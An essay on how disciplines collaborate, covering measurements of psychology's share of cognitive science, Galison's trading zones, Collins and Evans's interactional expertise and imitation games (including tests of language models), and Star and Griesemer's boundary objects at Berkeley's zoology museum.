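Alaşehir measured what papers were about, regardless of their authors' departments. He trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 18,000 highly cited articles from each of the six disciplines. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar vocabulary and contexts get similar lists. He then compared 10,552 papers from the society's conferences between 2010 and 2022 with each discipline.

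About 35% of the papers were most similar to linguistics and only 25% to psychology, followed by computer science at 17% and philosophy at 15%. About 90% were noticeably similar to at least two disciplines, most commonly three. Fewer papers resembled anthropology than resembled a mixture of astronomy, business, energy and other unrelated subjects.

The model's weaknesses probably make the field look more interdisciplinary than it is. In an earlier test, the model matched 96% of computer science articles to the right discipline but only 67% of psychology articles, so it may well classify a psychologist's paper about language as linguistics. Another version of the analysis, which treated each year's papers as a single long document, gave linguistics a similarity of 0.75 in 2009 and 0.08 in 2010, too large a drop to reflect a real change in the conference. The results for individual papers are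 much steadier, but Alaşehir concedes that the method can't show how well a paper integrates the disciplines it resembles.

*Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community* (Oey, DeStefano and colleagues, 2020) analysed 11,553 conference papers from 2000 to 2019 and compared them with abstracts from a vision science conference. One measure was how likely two researchers who shared a co-author were to have written together. In cognitive science this became less likely over the years, which suggests that closed groups were opening up. The topics that authors studied also became harder to separate into distinct clusters.

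They also found that in both fields, people who studied similar topics were more likely to start working together, though the effect was weaker in cognitive science. Among people who had already published together, those with less similar interests were more likely to do so again the next year. This is encouraging, because a collaboration across subjects has to continue past its first paper to be of much use.

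But these are topics, not disciplines. A computer found the hundred topics from patterns of words, so a psychologist of memory who works with a psychologist of language would count as crossing from one to another. Oey and colleagues also mention that the cliques may have loosened simply because each author was publishing more papers. Some of the mixing is probably real, but the study can't show how much of it happened between disciplines.

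Citation studies give the field some of its best results. Goldstone and Leydesdorff (2006), in *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*, studied what the society's journal, *Cognitive Science*, cited and who cited it. According to Alaşehir, the journal drew most heavily on psychology and was cited most heavily in computer science. *Dynamic Animations of Journal Maps* (2009) measured how often a journal lay on the shortest path between two others in a network of 164 journals. *Cognitive Science* scored 30.3% in 2004, compared with 5.1% for the runner-up, which means it was linking fields that otherwise had little to do with each other.

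*How Multidisciplinary Are the Multidisciplinary Journals Science and Nature?* scored articles by the variety of fields they cited. Cognitive science articles averaged 0.54, against 0.22 for cell biology. In an older benchmark, neuroscience scored highest of any discipline, at 0.43. Citing another field is a fairly weak form of exchange, though, since a psychologist can cite a paper on neural networks without using anything in it. *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* tracked citations in the journal *Cognitive Science* from 1980 to 2011, and Alaşehir reports that it found cognitive science splitting from philosophy and AI at an accelerating rate.

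### Why the measures disagree

Psychology's share of the field ranges from a quarter to more than three-quarters, depending on who is counting.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentner | Authors in two issues of the journal per decade | 1978 and 2008 | About 25%, then over 50% |
| Goldstone and Leydesdorff | Keywords on submissions to the journal | 2005 | 51% |
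| Cooper | Disciplines named on submissions to the journal | 2002–2006 and 2015–2019 | 78%, then 71% |
| Abburu and Mukherjee | First authors' departments, two journals | 2012–2022 | 57% |
| Alaşehir | Conference papers whose text is closest to psychology | 2010–2022 | 25% |

The same paper can be evidence both that psychology dominates cognitive science and that the field's disciplines are mixing, depending on how disciplines are measured. Suppose two people in a psychology department, one of whom trained as a computer scientist, build a simulation of how toddlers learn verbs. A count by department would classify both as psychologists, but they may list their disciplines as psychology, linguistics and computer science. A language model may classify the paper as mostly linguistics, and a study of co-authors may record a link between two distant topics.

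This explains most of the disagreement. An author has one main department but may name several disciplines, so Cooper's figures for psychology are higher than Abburu and Mukherjee's. Psychologists write a great deal about language, so Alaşehir's figure is much lower than either. The choice of publications also matters. Cheng and colleagues drew their abstracts from far more journals and found AI and neuroscience prominent, especially after 2012, so computer scientists may still be working on cognition but publishing elsewhere.

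It doesn't explain everything, because Goldstone and Leydesdorff's 51% and Cooper's 78% both come from submissions to the same journal in overlapping years. The two counts may have grouped authors' entries differently. They differ by 27 points, while Cooper's figures for psychology changed by only 7 points in more than a decade. A small rise or fall is therefore weak evidence of change unless the same method was used throughout.

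The counts are compatible with a field in which psychologists do most of the work and borrow freely from linguistics and computer science. That would be an achievement, and it fits the change in psychologists' practice that Gentner credits to cognitive science. But a psychologist who borrows a modelling technique may not notice when its assumptions fail, and the field now has fewer computer scientists to point it out.

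### Whether anyone wanted a single theory

One of the society's journals published eleven commentaries on Núñez and colleagues' article, and much of the argument was about what the field had been meant to achieve. Norman and Collins had told Gentner that they never expected a single theory. Norman added that no discipline has a single coherent view, and gave physics, chemistry and biology as examples. He couldn't imagine one theoretical perspective uniting the study of neurons with the study of metaphor.

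Cooper agreed that many early researchers had never intended to create a coherent interdisciplinary field. He also rejected a second standard, which the original article took from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos judged a research programme by whether its core assumptions kept leading to successful new predictions. Cooper thought this standard unsuitable for judging an entire discipline, which may contain many research programmes.

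The historical record is mixed on whether early proponents of cognitive science wanted a coherent theoretical framework. *Where is Cognitive Science Now?*, an abstract for the society's 2020 conference, argues that many did, and cites Collins's 1977 editorial among its evidence. But in that editorial Collins complained about fragmented journals and asked only for a place to talk, which is close to what he remembered forty years later. Miller's dream of a unified science is better evidence for the abstract's claim.

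Other commentators argued that the field was healthier than the indicators suggested. In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) called it thriving in research and education. In *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, French (2019) accepted that the field had not followed the path its founders expected, but thought it "alive and well". According to Alaşehir's summary, Broude and colleagues thought the shortage of departments was a political and managerial problem that had little to do with the field's ideas. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, thought it was too early to announce the end of the field and, by Alaşehir's account, was open to calling it "cognitive sciences".

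Robert Goldstone argued in *Becoming cognitive science* (2019) that cognitive science has a coherent subject, namely what minds are, where they come from and how they work. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the field has no identity, but a field can have a coherent subject without its disciplines having joined. Goldstone himself called the enterprise "fragile and perhaps inherently unstable".

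The commentators also disagreed about whether psychology's dominance was bad. Gentner, who defended the field's variety of theories, thought that dominance by one discipline was a serious threat. According to Alaşehir, Paul Rosenbloom and Kenneth Forbus welcomed the field's closeness to psychology as a result of common goals, though they wanted more AI. Vinod Goel sided with Núñez and colleagues and compared the field to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called pre-science, in which rival approaches still compete over the basics. Abburu and Mukherjee later concluded that a merger with psychology was largely a given and needed no apology.

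Núñez, Allen and colleagues replied to their critics in *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'* (2020). They said they had never pronounced the field dead or demanded one monolithic theory. They had claimed that cognitive science began as a multidisciplinary field and stayed one. They argued that a variety of approaches was not evidence against this, because a multidisciplinary field has variety too. They were right about that, but their first article had also said that the field failed to produce a successful research programme, so the critics had some reason to read it as a harsher judgement of the field.

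Norman's comparison with physics doesn't quite answer them either. Physics has no single theory, but its students almost everywhere learn mechanics and electromagnetism, and a researcher in one branch can usually follow the basics of another. Núñez and colleagues' finding about degrees suggests that cognitive science has nothing equivalent. A field can reasonably do without a single theory, but its members probably need some common training to check one another's work.

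### What the institutions secured

The journal and the society kept cognitive science going through changes that might have broken up a looser group. Connectionists could attack the founders' assumptions without starting a rival field. The field also took in new subjects such as child development, animal cognition and education, although none of them was among the hexagon's six disciplines. The Macy group was friendlier in some ways, but it had no way to continue its arguments once its sponsor stopped funding the meetings.

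The institutions could not control which disciplines stayed. As psychologists became more numerous, they presumably supplied more of the reviewers. Gentner warned of a "rich get richer" effect, because people recognise excellent work more easily in their own area. By 2024, 12 of the 16 members of the society's executive board had posts in psychology departments, according to Abburu and Mukherjee. The society has introduced an award for disciplinary diversity and integration, and Gentner proposed that its review boards include all the constituent disciplines.

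The linguist Matthew Goldrick doubts that inviting more people will be enough, because he thinks the underlying problem is a narrow view of what counts as evidence about the mind. If he is right, an anthropologist who joins the review board will still see colleagues reject fieldwork because it has no controlled experiment, and will probably leave soon.

Psychology may nevertheless be the reason cognitive science survived without an agreed curriculum, when cybernetics did not. Psychology departments already had students, posts and a standard training in experiments and statistics, which cognitive scientists could rely on while they argued about everything else. Cyberneticians had no single discipline willing to take in the whole field. With only two cases, this is no more than a plausible explanation. It would also account for the reviewers' preference for experiments, since people who learned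 their methods in a psychology department would naturally expect a good paper to include one.

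## Trading zones and the people who can talk across fields

Members of the Cognitive Science Society shared a journal but often disagreed about what counts as evidence about the mind. Physicists have a version of the same problem, though they look far more united. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that a theory largely defines its own terms. Newton and Einstein both wrote about "mass", but Kuhn thought they meant different things by it, and that nobody could fully translate one theory into the other. If he was right, it is hard to see how physicists with different theories could work together, or even find out which of them was wrong.

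Peter Galison, a historian of physics, noticed that physicists with different theories managed to talk to each other all the time. His *Trading Zone* describes the arguments over the electron's mass in the early 1900s. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz believed that this mass came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, though Abraham pictured a rigid sphere and Lorentz one that flattened as it moved. Einstein set aside what electrons were made of and began with how people measure space and time. All three still accepted that the same experiments could show whose theory was right. Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer used electric and magnetic fields to measure the mass of very fast electrons. When Kaufmann's results contradicted Lorentz's theory, Lorentz wrote, "I am, therefore, at the end of my Latin." Einstein suspected that Kaufmann had made mistakes, but he still worked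 out predictions for the experimenters to test.

### Trading without agreeing

Galison found an explanation in anthropological accounts of trade between groups that understand the world very differently. In one Colombian valley, some peasants secretly baptised money. A godparent hid a peso note in one hand while the priest baptised a child, and people believed that the note, not the child, received the baptism and the name. The note's owner would later spend it while quietly calling its name, and expect it to come back with other notes from the recipient's pocket. The landowners thought of money as neutral, but a peasant and a landowner could still agree on the price of eggs.

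A trading zone, in Galison's sense, is a setting like that shop, where groups with different theories and aims coordinate locally without agreeing overall. In physics, theorists give experimenters predictions, and experimenters give them results. A theorist may be convinced that a particle exists because the theory fails without it, while the experimenter considers it just a curious idea to check in the next run. They need to agree on what would count as finding the particle, but they can disagree about why it is worth looking for.

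Wartime radar is an example of such a trade. Galison (2010), in *Trading with the Enemy*, explains that neither physicists nor radio engineers could build microwave radar alone. The engineers needed the physicists' theory to make circuits work at microwave frequencies, and the physicists had no experience designing equipment. Both groups wanted working radar because they might lose the war without it.

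The engineers often replaced a complicated component with an "equivalent circuit", a simpler one with the same relation between input and output. For example, two 6-ohm resistors in parallel draw the same current from a battery as a single 3-ohm resistor, so an engineer who cares only about the current can treat them as one. During the war, the American theorist Julian Schwinger worked on finding equivalent circuits for microwave devices, whose insides were much harder to analyse.

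After the war, Schwinger took the same approach to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. He learned to ignore details of a particle collision that didn't affect the final state. This became the basis of his version of renormalization, which lets physicists make finite, precise predictions with the theory. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had worked on radar in Japan, also reformulated the theory, and both men said their radar work had been important. Two such accounts from opposite sides of the war are stronger evidence of radar's influence than one, though either man might have found the method some other way.

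### From one number to a shared language

Galison also borrowed from linguists who study how people talk when they have no common language. Such people may start with a jargon, which is little more than a few shared words. A pidgin adds simple rules for combining the words, but nobody grows up speaking it, as children can with a creole, which is a richer language. Galison's model was Police Motu, a pidgin in Papua New Guinea that expanded until people used it for radio programmes and everyday life.

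The radar work gave physicists a new way of calculating, but it did not turn physics and engineering into one field. Galison has a better example, from mathematics, of growth towards a common language. Geometers had long tried to count the curves of each degree, or level of complexity, that fit on a certain surface. They had found 2,875 of the first degree and, in 1986, 609,250 of the second. By 1990, two Norwegian mathematicians had used a computer to count those of the third. Meanwhile, physicists working on string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, said they could calculate the third-degree count by studying how strings collide.

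The mathematicians' answer was 2,682,549,425, and the physicists' was 317,206,375. Neither group could follow the other's methods, but they could see that at least one answer was wrong. The mathematicians then found and corrected a mistake in their program, and got the physicists' number. Each side now had a good reason to learn what the other was doing. Over the next few years they developed a limited shared vocabulary and set of procedures, wrote papers together, and began to discuss how to train students who could move between the two fields.

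The geometers and physicists disagreed about almost everything in their methods, but they could calculate the same quantity independently, so a mistake by either group showed up as a mismatch between their results. The Macy group had no such check when it argued about the unconscious.

Galison gives biochemistry as an example of a creole because students can now train in it from the start. He adds that a jargon need not develop further. Some Korean-English pidgins from the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped for a field called "neutronics", but it barely developed.

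### Four kinds of trading zone

By 2007 people were using "trading zone" for almost any partnership between disciplines. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, with Michael Gorman, tried to make the term more precise by asking whether the groups cooperate freely or under coercion, and whether they end up with one culture or keep their own. According to the abstract in Cardiff University's *Publications*, groups freely developing a new language is only one of four possibilities. *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* gives the names Collins, Evans and Gorman use for all four.

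| Type | How the groups come together | What happens to their cultures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-language | Freely | They merge into a new one | Biologists and chemists create biochemistry |
| Fractionated | Freely | They stay distinct | Physicists build a microscope for biologists, and each group keeps to its own work |
| Subversive | Under pressure | One takes over the other | Computer scientists run psychology experiments because reviewers insist on them |
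| Enforced | Under pressure | They stay distinct | A hospital orders nurses to follow a risk score that only its statisticians understand |

The pressure in the third example is mild, since nobody has to submit a paper to a cognitive science journal. Radar is also hard to classify. The war pushed the two groups together and the physicists controlled the programme, but the physicists adopted methods from the engineers. Coercion and merging both come in degrees, so many real collaborations fall between the types. Collins, Evans and Gorman allow for some of this, saying that one zone can contain another and that a collaboration can change type over time.

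Stephens and Stephens describe a fractionated zone in *Interdisciplinary Projects as an Expert-Network*. Biologists, physicists and engineers spent four years developing ways to track stem cells inside the body. For one part of the project, the physicists developed a microscope system that could image cells without damaging them. The biologists supplied cells, the knowledge to write about them accurately, and a clear idea of what a biologist would need to see. Neither group did the other's hands-on work of growing cells or altering the microscope.

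After 29 interviews and regular visits to project meetings, Stephens and Stephens concluded that the team had developed only a limited common language. The specialists mostly accepted simplified versions of their own terms rather than inventing new ones. One of the two authors led the project, so their favourable view of the arrangement is partly an insider's. But their description shows that people can exchange materials and knowledge for years without their disciplines merging.

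### Learning to talk like a physicist

Someone in a project like that has to understand more than one group. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) introduced a distinction that helps describe this understanding. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently with its specialists without being able to do their work.

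Collins had himself in mind. For about a decade from the mid-1990s, he attended conferences and workshops on gravitational waves, ripples in space that massive objects make as they accelerate. He could not do the calculations or help build a detector, but he found he could discuss technical questions with the physicists over lunch.

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) make the more general claim that a person can come to understand a practice through conversation alone. Their original example was Madeleine, a woman described by Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. The strongest form of their hypothesis is that someone with interactional expertise could do as well as a practitioner in any test using only language.

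Collins and Evans have tested this with "imitation games", in which a judge puts written questions to a practitioner and to someone who knows only the talk, and tries to tell them apart. When they began tests with blind people in 2007, they didn't really believe their hypothesis and wanted to find where it failed, but to their surprise they couldn't. They admit, though, that the hypothesis is hard to refute. If someone fails, a defender can say the person hadn't heard enough of the talk, and if someone passes, a critic can say the person learned partly from practice.

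*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports two tests of Collins's own expertise. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which another physicist and Collins each answered. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

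Collins repeated the exercise in 2015, when he had been attending far fewer meetings and suspected he was out of date. This time, several kinds of people answered eight questions and marked the answers. Each answer earned between 1 point, for not knowing the subject, and 4, so the maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
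|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The groups are too small for a two-point difference to mean much. The gap between Collins and the astronomers is harder to dismiss, since the astronomers had physics degrees and had attended seminars on gravitational waves. Years of conversation with specialists seem to have taught him more about this subject than general training in physics taught them. But he answered in words, and a test that required a calculation would have immediately shown that he wasn't a physicist.

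In the third column of marks, social scientists with no background in the subject gave all four groups between 17 and 20, so they could hardly tell an expert from an amateur. Collins also asked two physicists from other specialities to mark the answers, and one of them did little better. An organisation hiring an economist or biologist probably can't judge the candidates unless it already has someone who knows the field.

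### How fluency fades, and what reading leaves out

Collins gave his own answers 28 points and the physicists' answers 23. The second question asked why engineers might build a detector underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity as wind altered the density of the air. After many inquiries, he discovered that he had marked down correct answers. His view had been the accepted one ten years earlier, but physicists now worried more about ripples in the ground from seismic noise.

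This kind of mistake is easy to miss, since an outdated expert sounds as fluent as a current one. Collins thinks he could have corrected his technical errors in a short conversation, but knowing whom to believe was harder to recover. Early in the discussion of the first detected gravitational wave, he saved emails from 45 people and roughly knew only 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

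Papers don't supply this knowledge of people either. In 1996 Joe Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost credibility, published a paper linking his signals to bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked physicists about it, he found that only he had read it. They had decided from Weber's reputation that it wasn't worth their time. Such a judgement can be unfair, but specialists don't have time to read everything.

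Martin Weinel's study of the South African president Thabo Mbeki, summarised on Cardiff University's list, shows how badly an outsider can go wrong by reading alone. Mbeki read some papers on the toxicity of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies, and barred public hospitals from using it for this purpose. A few maverick scientists thought the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. Mbeki could follow their papers but did not know that other specialists gave them little weight. Weinel says the consequences were tragic for tens of thousands of babies.

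Some people learn to talk across fields without a decade of conferences. The French research institutes INSERM and INRA have convened panels of scientists from many disciplines to review evidence on subjects such as animal pain and stress at work. The panels' managers had a general scientific training but were not specialists in the subjects under review. They asked each scientist to present their own field's literature to the others, and questioned anyone who left out a rival school's papers. The managers also drafted the joint summary. Panel members found it easier to criticise a manager's draft than a colleague's, so they raised disagreements that nobody had mentioned before.

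The managers learned much of this by running panels, including some that went badly. The panel on animal pain, for example, began with mostly livestock specialists and brought in work from the cognitive sciences too late to discuss it properly. The managers' fluency was looser than the kind Collins describes, because they had to follow an argument among specialists but didn't have to pass as specialists themselves. This looser fluency may be enough for many collaborations.

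### Whether language models have it

The talk Collins and Evans describe happens within a community and includes corrections and gossip, most of which never reach print. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text and take no part in laboratory life, but because they miss this unprinted talk, they are an imperfect test of whether talk alone is enough for expertise. Collins has argued since the 1990s that computers cannot be intelligent because they cannot be socialised into a community.

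Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that people mistake language models' fluency for expertise. They asked several models to write up an imaginary discovery in which LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two responses mentioned that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None mentioned that LIGO could not have detected the event because the signal's frequency would be too low. When asked whether such detectors could pick up an unusual kind of wave, some models gave suggestions that ignored basic facts, such as that nobody can turn a detector several kilometres long.

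These are real errors, and a physicist in the field would probably have caught them. But the first prompt told the models to write a paper, not to check the claim, and Collins and colleagues concede that their questions lay outside mainstream discussion. Two experts gave GPT-5.1 between 7 and 9 out of 10 on elementary questions, such as what gravitational waves are. Stronger models have come out since. Giving the same prompts to physicists from neighbouring fields would also be useful, since the astronomers in Collins's own test did not do very well.

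A more conventional imitation game had a different result. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran 36 games in Finnish, in which a judge questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 and tried to pick the person. They expected the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The "identification ratio", which is right answers minus wrong ones, divided by the total, was (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03, where 0 means the judges did no better than chance.

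With only 36 games, the true ratio could plausibly be as high as 0.35, or about two right answers for every wrong one, so the judges' reasons are useful evidence too. When they relied on style, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right, with a ratio of −0.35. They did somewhat better with questions about personal memories and feelings. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

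The two results are compatible because the Finnish judges were members of the public trying to identify a fellow Finn, while Collins's were specialists trying to identify a colleague. A model can pass as an ordinary member of a society and still give a specialist bad advice. For someone who wants a model to explain economics to an engineer, the Finnish result is mainly a warning, because natural, colloquial language made the judges more likely to trust the wrong answer.

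### Objections to the trading zone

Critics say that comparing science to a market is misleading because it suggests a deal between equals. Galison replies that unequal groups trade too, and that the interesting question is what each side contributes. Linguists have found that in some pidgins the weaker group supplies the grammar and the stronger one the vocabulary. He suspects that in radar work, similarly, the engineers supplied ways of calculating and the physicists supplied the terms.

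This is good evidence that influence can also flow upwards, but it doesn't fully address power. The engineers' methods shaped quantum electrodynamics, yet Schwinger and Tomonaga won the Nobel Prizes. A discipline can make an important contribution and still have no say over which problems the collaboration takes on. Stephens and Stephens cite research on partnerships in which one field simply serves another, as bioinformatics may serve biology.

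Another complaint is that scientific "pidgins" are only a metaphor. Galison answers that we already speak of programming languages and the language of algebra, and that diagrams also have rules for combining their parts. He even speaks of "wordless pidgins". The comparison is useful when it leads a historian to ask which rules came from which group, but less useful for measurement, since it is hard to say exactly when a jargon has become a pidgin.

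The most serious difficulty is that we judge these cases in hindsight. We call biochemistry a creole because it succeeded, and we know that neutronics failed because few people have heard of it. Galison limits the idea to groups with reasonably stable practices of their own, so it does not apply to every conversation. But he acknowledges that we still need to understand why some disputes give way to a trading zone and others do not. Collins and Evans complain about people who use the term in a "lite" way, as if naming a trading zone explained how it worked.

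In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix object that Collins's category treats activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators as if they knew the same sort of thing. Imitation games partly answer this objection, because they can distinguish people who know a field's language from people who only claim to. A project's leaders could also run one before they know whether the project will succeed, which reduces the problem of hindsight.

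### Tasks before theories

If Galison is right, disciplines should usually start by cooperating on a narrow task, and agree on theory later or not at all. The geometers and string theorists started with one number, and the stem-cell team needed usable images of cells. Galison also cites Boyd Fuller's study of water disputes in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers had values they could not reconcile. They made progress by negotiating a limited set of water-management recommendations, and nobody had to give up a deeply held view.

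These examples are mostly successes, picked by people who already liked the idea, so they are weak evidence that a narrow task makes success more likely. A better test would follow many new collaborations from the start, including the ones that fail. If collaborations that first agreed on a general theory lasted longer and produced better work, the prediction would be wrong.

Alignment researchers could apply the idea of a trading zone to the reward models they train on human ratings. An economist, a psychologist and an engineer may never agree on what a preference is, but they can agree to check whether a model trained on one group's ratings predicts the choices of another group, or of the same people a month later. Each would explain a failure differently, but all three could see that the model had failed.

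Somebody also has to notice when the three mean different things by "preference", which is why some people need to be fluent in two fields. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) suggest that one or two "ambassadors" from each group immerse themselves in the other's conversation and then represent its thinking to their colleagues. This takes much less effort than training everyone in both fields. But an ambassador's knowledge will go out of date if they lose touch with the other field, as Collins's did, and colleagues who know only one field are unlikely to notice.

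## Boundary objects and agreed methods

It takes years to become fluent in another field, and the fluency fades. Groups can also cooperate through things they all use, such as a map or a collection, even if nobody in one group could pass for a member of another. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer called these things boundary objects in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, between 1907 and 1939. They credited the museum's success to boundary objects and to standardised methods of collecting. Later writers mostly took up the boundary objects, but the methods made amateurs' specimens usable as scientific evidence.

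### One museum, several purposes

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, staff and expeditions. She saw California's wildlife disappearing as people settled the land, and wanted a record of it. She was an amateur collector who contributed more than 20,000 specimens, but she had little interest in scientific theory.

Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, cared a great deal about theory. Darwin had argued that animals adapt through natural selection, but had said little about how their surroundings change. Grinnell thought that changing environments drove selection. To show this, he needed to know which species lived together in particular places, and he needed samples from those places over many years. He also hoped to make Berkeley "a center of authority on this coast".

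The amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions, wanted to protect the landscape and hoped to contribute to scholarly research. Most of the trappers wanted money. Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to stop them from hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls. The university wanted prestige, and was happy to have a museum as long as Alexander paid for it. Grinnell consoled her by saying that such men "don't know any better" when the university's president praised her work in terms of its cost.

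A single bobcat could satisfy all of them. The trapper got paid, Alexander preserved a specimen of California's disappearing wildlife, and the university gained a larger collection. Grinnell could use the animal as evidence that bobcats lived at a certain altitude, as long as someone had recorded the altitude.

Field notes also had several uses. On 20 March 1911 Louise Kellogg, who collected with Alexander, wrote that animals had robbed two of her traps, and that she had caught two voles in 21 traps set in the grass. The entry reads like a hunting diary, but a biologist could use the numbers to tell whether a small catch was due to few voles or few traps.

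The collectors' maps of California showed campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show "life zones", an ecological classification of regions. Grinnell and Alexander had deliberately concentrated on their own part of the country. This suited the conservationists and a state university, and gave Grinnell a region small enough to study closely.

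### Four types of boundary object

A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. It is fairly vague when the groups share it, and each group makes it more specific for its own work. Star and Griesemer described four types and said there were more.

| Type | What it is | Example from the museum | What it helps with |
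|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An ordered collection from which each group takes what it needs | The stored specimens | One person studies a single bird, another all the birds of a valley |
| Ideal type | A simplified description that fits no single case exactly | A species | Some people think about particular animals, others about general categories |
| Coincident boundaries | Things with the same outline but different contents | The two kinds of map of California | Groups with different goals work separately on the same area |
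| Standardised form | A form that everyone fills in the same way | The form collectors completed for each animal | People work far apart and may never meet |

An ideal type can be useful even if it is wrong. Star gave an example in a 2010 essay on the origins of the concept of boundary objects, published in German in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (Star, 2017). In the nineteenth century, the physiologist David Ferrier mapped the functions of monkeys' brains by stimulating them electrically. He could not do this to people, so he copied the circles from his monkey map onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to using a plan of the Paris Metro to explain traffic in Cleveland.

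Ferrier's paper was a great success. Doctors and laboratory researchers could point to its drawing when they talked to each other, and each group adapted the drawing when they needed a more accurate map. The drawing helped them cooperate, but their cooperation was no evidence that its circles were in the right places.

### The collecting rules

In a handout called "Suggestions as to Collecting", Grinnell told his students to number everything from an expedition in one series, including nests, eggs and roadkill. They had to record exactly where they found each animal, including the altitude and county, and pack even the contents of its cheek pouches in labelled envelopes. They also had to "Attend minutely to proper punctuation". He wanted full notes, including facts that seemed worthless, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need.

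These rules were strict, but Grinnell had to keep them simple because collectors had to follow them while camping, trapping and bargaining with farmers. The rules covered only how to record an animal, so collectors could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory or agreeing with Grinnell's.

Grinnell and his colleagues used the records to work out what kept a species within its range. They listed the animals found at each place and mapped where each species lived. They also mapped conditions such as temperature and rainfall. Then they laid the maps over one another and looked for the conditions that best matched the edges of the ranges.

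Suppose the museum has 50 gophers of one kind, and 48 of them come from places with less than 40 centimetres of rain a year. If collectors set just as many traps in wetter places and caught hardly any of these gophers there, rainfall may limit their range, or something that varies with rainfall may, such as the soil. But if half the labels give only the nearest town, nobody can tell whether those gophers came from the drier places or the wetter ones.

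Collectors can also distort the results by keeping only unusual animals, which makes those animals look more common than they are. Grinnell was willing to buy good specimens, but he had more faith in "the salaried field man who turns in everything he finds".

While going through the museum's papers, Star found a dried-out bluebird in a box of expedition receipts. With it was a letter from a man who had found the bird in his front yard and asked Grinnell what kind it was. Grinnell had kept the bird, but not as a specimen. A curator told Star that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat".

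Agreed methods do more for rigour than boundary objects do. Groups can share an object as long as they all recognise it, even if everything they believe about it is false. But when a collector records where, when and how he caught an animal, a critic can check the record by returning to the same place in the same month, or point out that all the evidence for a claim came from one collector. The members of the Macy group all recognised the concept of feedback, but they never agreed on how to measure what a neurosis regulates.

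The rules also solved a problem of trust. Grinnell only had to judge whether an amateur had followed the procedure, which is much easier than judging whether he or she was a good biologist. This let people contribute evidence to a science they had never studied.

A shared method can also spread mistakes. If Grinnell had left altitude out of his instructions, nearly all the collectors would have left it out of their notes. Star and Griesemer studied only one museum, and a successful one, so we can't tell how well it would have done without the rules. But several other American museums adopted them, and Berkeley was still teaching them in the 1980s, which suggests that biologists with other interests found them useful too.

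### Star's complaint

Google Scholar listed more than 6,300 citations of the 1989 paper by April 2016, according to Huvila, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Boundary Objects in Information Science*. Researchers had by then applied the term to cancer, gender, water, metaphors and musical scores. Star wrote in 2010 that people kept asking her whether everything was a boundary object. She had never wanted to police the term, but she thought most of its users had kept only one part of the idea. Her full model has three parts:

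1. Different groups interpret the object differently.
2. Its form comes from the work they do together and the information they need for it.
3. The groups move back and forth between a vague version that they share and more precise versions of their own.

Most researchers had concentrated on the different interpretations of a boundary object. In the abstract of the essay's French edition, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star complained that they had often confused these interpretations with the movement between vague and precise versions of the object. Almost anything is open to interpretation, so a researcher who looks only for different interpretations will find boundary objects everywhere. Psychologists had similarly kept Shannon's word "capacity" but forgotten the conditions under which it applied.

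Star also thought that the concept worked best at the scale of organisations. She didn't think we learn much by calling the American flag a boundary object just because many people interpret it differently. She would rather have studied how the people who make, advertise and sell flags work together. She was doubtful about single words too, with some exceptions. A word on the Rosetta Stone might qualify if archaeologists and classicists were working together to interpret it.

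### Who designs the object

Whoever designs a shared form gains some control over everyone who fills it in. Huvila and colleagues report that early discussions of boundary objects already recognised this. When one group translates its ideas for another, it also tries to get its own interpretation accepted. According to doc.surf's encyclopaedia entry *boundary object*, Isto Huvila argued in a study of archaeological reports that people who create a boundary object always express some group's dominance.

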